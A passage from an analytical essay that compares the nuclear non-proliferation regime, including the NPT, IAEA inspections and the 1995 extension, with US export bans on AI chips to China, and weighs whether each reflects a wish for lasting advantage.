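The same window is dangerous for the second state, especially near the end, when its project is advanced enough to alarm the leader but can't yet protect the state from attack. Gordin describes how Soviet officials handled this danger. In 1947 Molotov hinted that the atomic secret was no longer a secret, which might make the Americans hesitate to strike. After the 1949 test, it suited the Soviet government to say nothing, since an announcement might provoke an attack before it had built up a stockpile.

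China faced a similar danger. American officials considered attacking its nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, but decided against an attack. They had enough warning to announce a few weeks beforehand that a Chinese test was coming. With AI, the leader might have no such warning. A rival could close a gap of several months with a single training run or theft, so a leader that wanted to act before then would have to decide early, on poor information.

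## What the nuclear non-proliferation regime preserved

Many of the states that could have built nuclear weapons never did, partly because the states that already had them worked to prevent it. The non-proliferation regime they set up consists of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), international inspections, rules for suppliers and alliance guarantees. It has helped to keep a few states ahead of nearly all the others for more than half a century. The regime is one of the best places to look for evidence on whether states seek to make technological advantages permanent.

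### How the regime works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. Its official text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them. Any other country with nuclear weapons can join only by giving them up, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

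The non-nuclear members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material, but the five nuclear-weapon states do not have to. Much of the inspectors' work is comparing a country's records with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, so inspectors try to detect any loss before it reaches that amount.

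Article IV gives every member the right to civilian nuclear technology, which is hard to separate from the military kind. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs roughly 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. A member can therefore lawfully acquire much of what it needs for a bomb and then leave the treaty. It only has to give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

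Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, in return for the non-nuclear members' agreement not to acquire nuclear weapons. It sets no deadline or penalty. The non-nuclear members cannot add either by outvoting the five nuclear-weapon states, since any amendment needs the approval of all five as well as a majority of all members.

India, which never joined the NPT, exposed a gap in these rules with its 1974 nuclear test. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, the main supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) explains that without such a cartel, more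 suppliers enter the market and compete for buyers, so a government that wants a bomb can choose among them.

Alliances reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend more than thirty countries that have none, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, and it might use nuclear weapons to do so. An ally that trusts this promise has less need for its own nuclear weapons, and Washington can threaten to withdraw the promise if an ally tries to build them.

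### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy feared and today's nine is a poor measure of what the regime achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had no reason to choose a low figure. Some countries also lost interest for reasons of their own, such as cost or public opposition. But the interest was real. The Carnegie Endowment lists six countries, including Italy, Sweden and West Germany, that dropped nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered in the 1960s. It lists another 16 that have since given up programmes or weapons,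 although three (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) had inherited Soviet warheads rather than built their own. If all 22 had built or kept weapons, the world would have more nuclear states than Kennedy feared.

Researchers disagree about how many of these decisions the regime explains. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman conclude that it substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. Those who credit the regime may disagree about which part of it mattered. A West German leader who gave up the idea of a national bomb could have been responding to the treaty, to the American soldiers stationed in the country, or to what the Soviet Union might have done.

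### The case for entrenchment

The historian Francis Gavin (2015) makes the broadest case that the United States was protecting its own power. *Strategies of Inhibition* argues that from the start of the nuclear age, the United States tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons "to friend and foe alike", using treaties, alliances, sanctions and the threat of military attack. Historians usually study these methods separately.

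The United States tried to keep even its allies from having nuclear weapons, which it would have had less reason to do if it had feared only its enemies. Gavin (2015) writes in *To Stem the Tide* that it threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with "pariah status or worse" if they built a bomb, and offered them protection if they did not. It also encouraged Britain to give up its nuclear weapons or place them under American control. Gavin thinks the main motive was freedom of action. The United States could outmatch almost any country with conventional forces, but a weak country with a few nuclear weapons could deter it. He quotes a senior official in George W. Bush's administration as saying, "My ideal number of nuclear-weapons states is one."

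American policy was less consistent than this suggests. Elisabeth Roehrlich, reviewing Gavin's article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), points to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology and arguably helped some countries towards a bomb. The United States also made exceptions. When it failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from developing nuclear weapons, it asked them not to test or reveal their weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help, and President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the objection aside "for the time being".

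American pressure was most effective after the Soviet collapse. In the 1960s both superpowers wanted the NPT to last indefinitely, but countries such as Switzerland and Italy refused to bind themselves forever while others kept their nuclear weapons. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a limited time. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, since they could demand progress on disarmament in return for extending the treaty.

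*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States overcame that leverage at the 1995 conference. Extension needed the votes of more than half of all members, whether or not they attended. Only 84 of the 140 members had taken part in the 1990 review, and with the same attendance the United States would have needed at least 71 of the 84 votes. It therefore got the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small countries had diplomats, and expected most of the newcomers to support it. It sent a delegation of 58, up from 25 in 1985, led by Vice President Al Gore. President Bill Clinton sent what the New York Times called "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico, which opposed the American proposal. Just before the conference, his secretary of state had remarked that American aid had saved Mexico's economy from collapse.

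Indonesia warned that extending the treaty indefinitely would mean "a permanent division of the world into nuclear haves and have-nots", and proposed renewing it every 25 years. Venezuela wanted to extend it for only five years. The conference approved an indefinite extension without a vote. The opponents received more frequent reviews and a list of goals, including a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on producing material for bombs, and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. A test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not come into force, and states have achieved neither of the other two goals.

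Craig and colleagues argue that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to preserve its dominance, which other countries could resist only with such weapons. If it had simply thought their spread was bad for everyone, they argue, it could have won over its critics by committing itself to disarm. They also find that the 1987 national security strategy mentioned the spread of nuclear weapons three times in 41 pages, while the strategy of 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing, mentioned it 31 times in 34 pages.

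These facts have other explanations too. Inspectors were uncovering a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq in 1991, which would have alarmed any American government. A promise to disarm might also have frightened allies who relied on American nuclear weapons and led some to build their own. Even so, the Clinton administration worked very hard to remove the treaty's end date, when it could have accepted a fixed extension that kept the treaty alive and left the bargain open to revision.

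The recognised nuclear states did not keep their side of the bargain either. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the world had about 38,000 nuclear weapons when the treaty took effect in 1970, and the number grew until 1986. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, but none of the five states has come close to giving up its weapons.

Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) gave this complaint its most famous name. Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, was defending the five nuclear tests India had carried out that May. He asked why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognised powers more secure. He also argued that the 1995 extension had made unequal rules permanent, and that India could not safely accept them because it had nuclear-armed neighbours and no ally to protect it.

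Singh was defending India's bomb, so his account of its motives deserves some suspicion. India had first tested a nuclear device more than twenty years before the treaty extension he blamed. A writer in the South Asian magazine Himal dismissed the talk of apartheid as an excuse and noted that India itself had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". One part of Singh's article was headed "Join the club", and India gained some of the privileges of membership in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology although it had never signed the NPT. Even if Singh's complaint was self-interested, the treaty does give five countries rights that it denies to everyone else, based on the date of their first test.

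### What the other members gained

Most countries have more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from an American one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values its own bomb at 3 and a neighbour's bomb at −5. If two neighbours both build one, each ends up with −2, which is worse than the 0 each would have if neither did. Yet each would gain 3 by building a bomb whatever the other did, so a simple promise not to build one would not last. A penalty of 4 would remove the temptation and leave both countries better off. Inspections backed by the threat of sanctions can supply such a penalty.

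This helps to explain why small countries asked for a treaty before the superpowers did. Gibbons (2021) notes that Ireland and others had been calling for one since the 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting only in the mid-1960s. Members also chose to join and can leave, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

Some of the others consented more freely than the rest. Craig and colleagues count 51 countries that joined in the 1990s, many of them newly independent. An experienced Argentine diplomat attributed his country's decision partly to "strong pressure" from the United States, and a senior Brazilian official described moving closer to "the order that had won". China joined in 1992, after the United States had punished it for sensitive exports to Pakistan and Iran and made nuclear cooperation depend on membership. These countries could have refused, but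 they would have been worse off for it.

The benefit of a neighbour forgoing nuclear weapons also does not explain why five states should be exempt. Non-nuclear members would be safer if the rules applied to everyone, and many of them have said so for decades. The popular account of the NPT as a grand bargain, in which these members gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology and eventual disarmament, is therefore incomplete. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, thinks that recent research on American pressure has done much to undermine it.

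A better objection to the charge of entrenchment is that no single state holds the advantage. The five recognised nuclear powers include the United States, Russia and China, each of which could destroy the others' cities. The NPT gives neither the United States nor Russia an advantage over the other.

### How the superpowers colluded

Coe and Vaynman try to combine the grand bargain with the view that the regime is a cartel run by the strong. In their model, neither the bargain nor the cartel would work without the other. The superpowers need most countries to comply willingly because they will use only limited resources on enforcement. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that 40 countries could build a bomb, that restraining an unwilling one takes 1 unit of the superpowers' resources a year, and that the superpowers will use no more than 6. If 35 countries comply because they prefer a world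 with few nuclear states, the superpowers can coerce the other five. If only 20 comply, the superpowers cannot coerce the other 20. The willing countries also depend on the coercion, because they abstain only if they expect their neighbours to do the same.

The superpowers also had to trust each other to some extent. If the United States stopped its allies from building bombs while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would be worse off. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, both changed their minds after France became a more troublesome member of NATO as it acquired the bomb, and China broke with Moscow. The superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were hard to manage, and became willing to commit resources to enforcement. Coe and Vaynman call this "collusion" because the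 two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux's collection, accepts that the superpowers colluded but disagrees about why. In the late 1950s the United States had placed nuclear weapons in allied countries, and by 1960 a congressional committee had found that American control over some of them was dangerously weak. That risk became much harder to accept once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, because an ally might drag the United States into a nuclear war. The Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany. One of its diplomats at the UN said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had signed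 the treaty, the Soviet Union did not criticise the test.

If Nuti is right, the superpowers were trying more to avoid a war with each other than to keep a privilege. The two motives are hard to separate, because a government that wants to control when a nuclear war might start also wants as few other governments as possible to be able to start one. In both accounts, the United States worked with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to restrain American allies.

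### The regime in 2026

The latest NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

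This was the third failure in a row, after disputes over the Middle East in 2015 and a Russian-occupied nuclear power station in Ukraine in 2022. Viet called it "disastrous for this regime", but Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the missing document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The head of the Russian delegation blamed American and Israeli actions, among other causes, in *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, an interview with Chernenko (2026) for the newspaper Kommersant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Six months later the divisions remained, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), an analysis for the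 UN's disarmament research institute.

The failure did not release any state from the treaty, which has had no end date since 1995. A loss of confidence in the other parts of the regime would do more damage. Anderson, Bell and Tretter argued in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) that American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were becoming less effective. *Non-Proliferation in an Age of Nuclear Weapons* (Ethik und Militär, 2026) lists political leaders in South Korea, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Germany and Ukraine who had suggested, more or less clearly, that nuclear weapons might make their countries safer.

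Several of these countries are American allies, and their doubts about American protection are growing. In a paper for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Hoell (2026) describes "a crisis of extended deterrence". Extended deterrence is the promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons. One response he considers is letting one or a few allies have nuclear weapons of their own, though he expects this to do far-reaching damage to the regime. The United States would then give up some of its advantage over its allies to strengthen its side against Russia and China.

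Cooperation between the great powers is failing too. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China that could end in the unchecked spread of nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict such a spread if the strongest states stopped enforcing the rules together.

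### Third parties and chief rivals

The regime is good evidence that powerful states try to preserve a lasting advantage over third parties. The United States did so under Democratic and Republican presidents, during and after the Cold War, even though it meant large alliance commitments and serious quarrels with friends. The advantage is not permanent, because a determined country can still build a bomb, as North Korea did. But the United States set no obvious limit on how long it wanted to keep the advantage, and in 1995 it fought to make the treaty indefinite.

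Preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons is a different aim from seeking permanent advantage over a chief rival. The United States and the Soviet Union could pursue non-proliferation together, and each needed the other's help to do it, but neither could have helped the other gain a permanent advantage over it. When the two aims conflicted, as they did over Pakistan, American leaders put the contest with the Soviet Union first.

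The regime is much weaker evidence of what the United States would have done to the Soviet Union if it had been able to disarm it safely. By 1968 it had no such option, so accepting the Soviet Union as a nuclear power took little restraint. Similarly, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, but four years after the test they signed a treaty that recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state. They tried to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons when they thought they could succeed, and otherwise came to terms with them.

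## Whether chip export bans resemble nuclear non-proliferation

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, whereas the United States is using export bans on AI chips to try to hold back its chief rival, China. Both supporters and critics of the bans still compare them with nuclear non-proliferation. If the bans have the same purpose as the non-proliferation regime, they suggest that the United States wants a similarly lasting advantage over China.

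### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department issued the first broad rules on AI chips in October 2022. They required American companies to get a licence, which the department would seldom grant, before selling China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slightly weaker models that the rules still allowed. The department banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another permitted chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data.

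The Biden administration's last and broadest measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the controls, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes it as a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights of some AI models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

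Donald Trump's policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China changed repeatedly during 2025. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025) recounts that his administration banned the sales in April and lifted the ban in July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August Trump agreed to speed up the licences if the US government received 15% of the sales. China then told its own companies not to buy the chip. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that Trump later allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, with a 25% tariff.

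The next big change tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been using American chips in foreign data centres, which the rules generally allowed. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is about the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip that dates from 2022. Because advanced chips could be diverted to China, the same rule also requires licences to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

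Congress was about to go further in December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three measures on chips and that Congress could pass it within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

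- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where advanced chips are or to monitor their stocks.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

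### What the bans are for

In 2022 the Commerce Department justified its chip export rules mainly by the danger that China would use the chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. A government could have that limited aim without wanting to keep China weak. But chips used to model a nuclear explosion can also be used to forecast the weather, and a seller can't control what a buyer does with them, so a ban meant to stop military uses stops most civilian ones too. In a statement on the 2026 rule, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the purpose was to close a way round existing restrictions, and that the United States wanted the world to adopt its technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" (BIS, 2026).

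In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first export rules, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Under the old policy, Chinese chips could improve as long as American ones did too. The new aim sets no limit on the lead, which gives the United States a reason to stop Chinese chips from improving at all.

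Sullivan's reason comes closest of all the official ones to a wish for permanent advantage. It does not amount to one, because he was talking about a lead in certain technologies and did not say how long it should last or what the United States would do with it. In April 2023 he denied that the restrictions were a "technology blockade" and called them narrowly tailored. He could have said this whatever the United States intended, so Chinese officials had little reason to believe it.

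Others defend the bans as a way to gain time. Smith and Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, write that export controls "were never designed to be 100% effective indefinitely" and that their purpose is to prolong an American advantage "during a critical period of AI development". Even a temporary ban could produce a permanent lead, as in Amodei's plan, if American AI began to improve itself rapidly before that period ended.

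Some people evidently have such a lead in mind. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, says strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". Harithas does not name these planners or endorse the idea, but he presents it as what is at stake in the chip bans. The length of a ban is therefore a poor guide to how long an advantage its supporters want. The 18 months in the AI Overwatch Act would be trivially short for an arms treaty, but they fall in the middle of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic recommends.

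The Trump administration has also used the bans to bargain. In July 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that when Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed him over his dealings with Xi while Washington argued about the controls. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The rule may be partly a bargaining tool, since the Treasury does not usually write export rules and Bessent was already handling AI talks with China, but BIS does not mention this in its statement.

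A government that thought chips would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to bargain them away for a 15% share of the revenue. However, Trump offered China older or weaker chips and held back the best ones, which is consistent with wanting to stay ahead while making money. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead, Trump wanted deals, and many members of Congress now want to limit his freedom to make them. The rules reflect all of these aims, so it would be a mistake to read a single long-term plan into them.

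### The two systems compared

| | Nuclear non-proliferation | Chip export bans |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines |
| Suppliers | 48 governments, including Russia and China | A few companies in the United States and allied countries |
| Consent | About 190 states joined a treaty | The United States decides and presses its allies |
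| Compensation | Civilian technology and a promise to disarm | None for China |
| Inspection | An international agency | American officials and sellers |
| Who is bound | All members, though five may keep their weapons | Sellers and foreign buyers, but not American AI developers |
| Civilian use | Allowed under inspection | Mostly blocked along with military use |
| Ageing | An old bomb still works | New chips overtake old ones within a few years |

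Chip export bans and nuclear non-proliferation both control a physical input because knowledge is hard to contain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. It points out that smugglers already move chips into China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

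That comparison overstates how scarce nuclear materials are. The main obstacle for later bomb projects was building plants to process the ore, more than getting the ore itself, and several countries managed to do so. No country has yet copied ASML's best machines, which are probably harder to reproduce than a centrifuge.

Chip export bans can keep a rival behind even if many chips are smuggled. A thousand smuggled chips are useful to a laboratory, but not enough to compete with one that has a hundred thousand. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to worry about losing even a few kilograms of plutonium, because one successful leak of nuclear material can create a new nuclear power.

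A supply cartel works only while buyers cannot get the goods elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group included both superpowers, and China joined in 2004. The chip suppliers are fewer and easier to supervise, but they exclude China, which has the most money and the strongest motive to compete with them. The suppliers also lose revenue by restricting sales to China. According to Faisal, ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

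The NPT offers nearly every state something in return for giving up the bomb, even if the nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain poorly. The chip bans offer China nothing, and no rule sets out what China would have to do to have them lifted. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections in July 2026 to the bills before Congress. The five countries that the November rule added did not agree to it either.

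Inspection is uneven in both systems, but an international agency carries out the nuclear checks, while the American government carries out the chip checks or has companies do it. In late November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips abroad to use software that tracks the processors for American audits. Nobody checks what American laboratories are building. The NPT places some duties on the nuclear powers, but the chip rules put no limit on American AI.

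China also loses more from the bans than NPT members lose from the treaty. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and a country that gives up the bomb may still build reactors. AI has uses in almost every industry, and a ban on the best chips affects all of them, so a Chinese hospital network would face much the same restriction as a missile designer.

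Unlike old bombs, old chips lose their value. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a stock of chips equal to 10% of one year's sales would equal 4% of the next year's and only 1.6% of the year after that. This helps the United States, because chips that get past the ban soon matter less. But the United States must also keep updating which chips it bans, and each update gives Nvidia, its customers and the Chinese government another chance to argue for looser limits.

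As written, the chip bans are harsher than the NPT but much easier to end. All five nuclear powers would have to agree to amend the treaty, while a president can drop a chip rule with one announcement, as Trump did in May 2025. A law would be harder to reverse, which is one reason Congress wants to pass one.

The bans more closely resemble CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 to 1994. Like the bans, CoCom targeted the chief rival, covered computers and machine tools with civilian uses, and offered its targets nothing in return. Its members wanted to keep the Soviet Union behind for as long as the Cold War lasted. They set no end date, but disbanded the committee a few years after the Soviet collapse had removed the threat. If the chip bans follow that pattern, they will last as long as Americans regard China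 as a threat, which could be a very long time.

### How much the bans have slowed China

CSIS forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. The gap in computing power would be even larger, because the American chips were better. The forecast left out smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign data centres. More than half of the Chinese total, 2.7 million chips, were models Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. For most of this period, the American government limited the quality of the chips China could buy more than the number.

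To compare chips of different strengths, researchers convert them into the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access, and estimated that China had the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimated how much computing Chinese companies' work would require, and arrived at 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their figures until both had finished. The second analyst admits that his method involves a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong.

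Harithas thinks how many chips each country has in total matters less than whether China can gather enough for one laboratory to match the best American ones. He thought China could already match a cluster of about 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and perhaps keep up as these grew to 500,000. If a single leading model needs millions of chips by 2030, smuggled, weakened and Chinese-made chips will no longer be enough.

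He also expects China to centralise its computing, citing a national network that aimed for 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). He converts this to about 75,000 H100s, fewer than one large American company had in a single cluster. Either the network was never meant for a race to AGI or, as Harithas suggests, the modest target was partly for show.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. It gives a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The cases behind the estimate range from a college student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways, by estimating how many chips left legitimate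 supply chains and how many chips dealers in China were selling, which is not a crime there. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone undetected.

Customs records also suggest that the chip ban leaks. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The November 2026 rule covers Malaysia for this reason. British customs officers also struggled to stop banned machinery exports two centuries ago, but in its last years that ban added less than 1% to a foreign manufacturer's costs. Computing is one of the largest expenses in AI, so a chip ban can hurt AI developers even if some chips get through.

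China's own chips have not closed the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The worst shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, which China is only beginning to produce. In 2025 Huawei relied partly on foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated, on assumptions generous to Huawei, that the company's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

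Yet Chinese chipmakers had 41% of their home market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by The Decoder. Both things can be true, because IDC counts cards regardless of their power and the bans keep Nvidia's best products out of that market. Britain's ban on exporting machinery similarly protected foreign machine makers. Smith and Burack reply that China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, starting long before the bans, and would pursue self-sufficiency whatever America sold it. They are probably right about the government's intentions, but Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and the bans gave them a reason to buy from Huawei.

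American officials may be underestimating this effort as they once underestimated the Soviet bomb. Smith and Burack cite a senior Commerce Department official who said in 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. IDC puts Huawei's shipments in China at about 812,000, roughly four times as many, and Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same. Foreign parts explain much of the difference, so Huawei might not be able to ship that many again.

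The effects on Chinese laboratories were becoming clearer by late 2026. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had already said that money was not his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In November, unnamed sources said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres, The Business Times reported. If Moonshot were three months behind the Americans when it released a model, it would be nine months behind just before the next release on a six-month schedule and 15 months behind on a yearly one.

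These were forecasts about a week-old rule, and Chinese companies were already adapting. Z.AI, whose next large model is late, released a smaller one that month and said its new design let it match models about three or four times its size. The evidence so far supports a delay of months, but it does not show that the bans can keep China behind permanently.

### The argument over the analogy

People who compare AI with nuclear technology want different things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have suggested an international body modelled on the IAEA, which would oversee everyone. Supporters of export bans want to keep one country from getting the means to compete. A person could support one idea without the other, but critics often attack both at once.

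An AI Frontiers article objects to the analogy mainly because AI is not a weapon and has far more uses than nuclear technology, and because the value of AI rises gradually. Even one old-fashioned bomb puts a country in a different position from a country with none, but a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. The article recommends standards for particular uses of AI, similar to those set by aviation and medicines regulators, and warns that working on an "IAEA for AI" would take time away from developing them.

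This describes AI well so far, and it explains why delaying a rival's access to chips helps the leader less than delaying a rival's bomb. But the article allows that superintelligence, which it calls an "ambiguous and unproven concept", might give its creator "a lasting first-mover advantage". AI would then have a threshold like the bomb's. For anyone who expects superintelligence soon, that possibility matters more than how AI has developed so far.

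Chatham House, a British think tank, disputes the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It argues that smuggling is too profitable to stop, that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and that countries also compete by putting AI to use. DeepSeek made a highly competitive model at low cost despite the bans. But American laboratories can apply the same improvements to many more chips, which weakens the efficiency argument. If an improvement doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a laboratory with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much computing power. Better algorithms help a follower reach a fixed level of ability sooner, but they do not by themselves help it catch a leader that is also improving.

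*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, offers the best defence of the analogy. It argues that governments should track AI chips much as they track nuclear material. This part of the paper is mainly about the risk that terrorists and other rogue groups might use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, which would threaten China as much as the United States. The two countries would therefore share a reason to control chips, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

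The present bans make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on controlling chips. Coe and Vaynman found that the nuclear regime depended on the strongest states enforcing it together. If China becomes a major chip exporter, any system for keeping chips from dangerous groups will need its help. A Chinese government that sees chip controls as a weapon against itself has little reason to help, and good commercial reasons to sell to countries the United States has restricted.

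### Making access conditional

Some proposals would bring chip controls closer to the NPT by offering something in return. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, would have member countries regulate their own most advanced AI for safety and share its benefits with others. Members would use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop countries outside the group from undercutting the rules. The United States, as the leader, would have to follow the safety rules too.

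The Diffusion Rule contained a weaker version of the same idea. It would have let most countries buy up to about 50,000 advanced chips, and twice as many if their governments signed an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. But the United States set the conditions, and China could not have qualified by meeting them. Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose deals that would be open to China in principle, on terms that keep a coalition of democracies ahead. Chatham House wants the United States to share control with its allies. It would also add checks on cloud customers and limits on who can use the strongest models.

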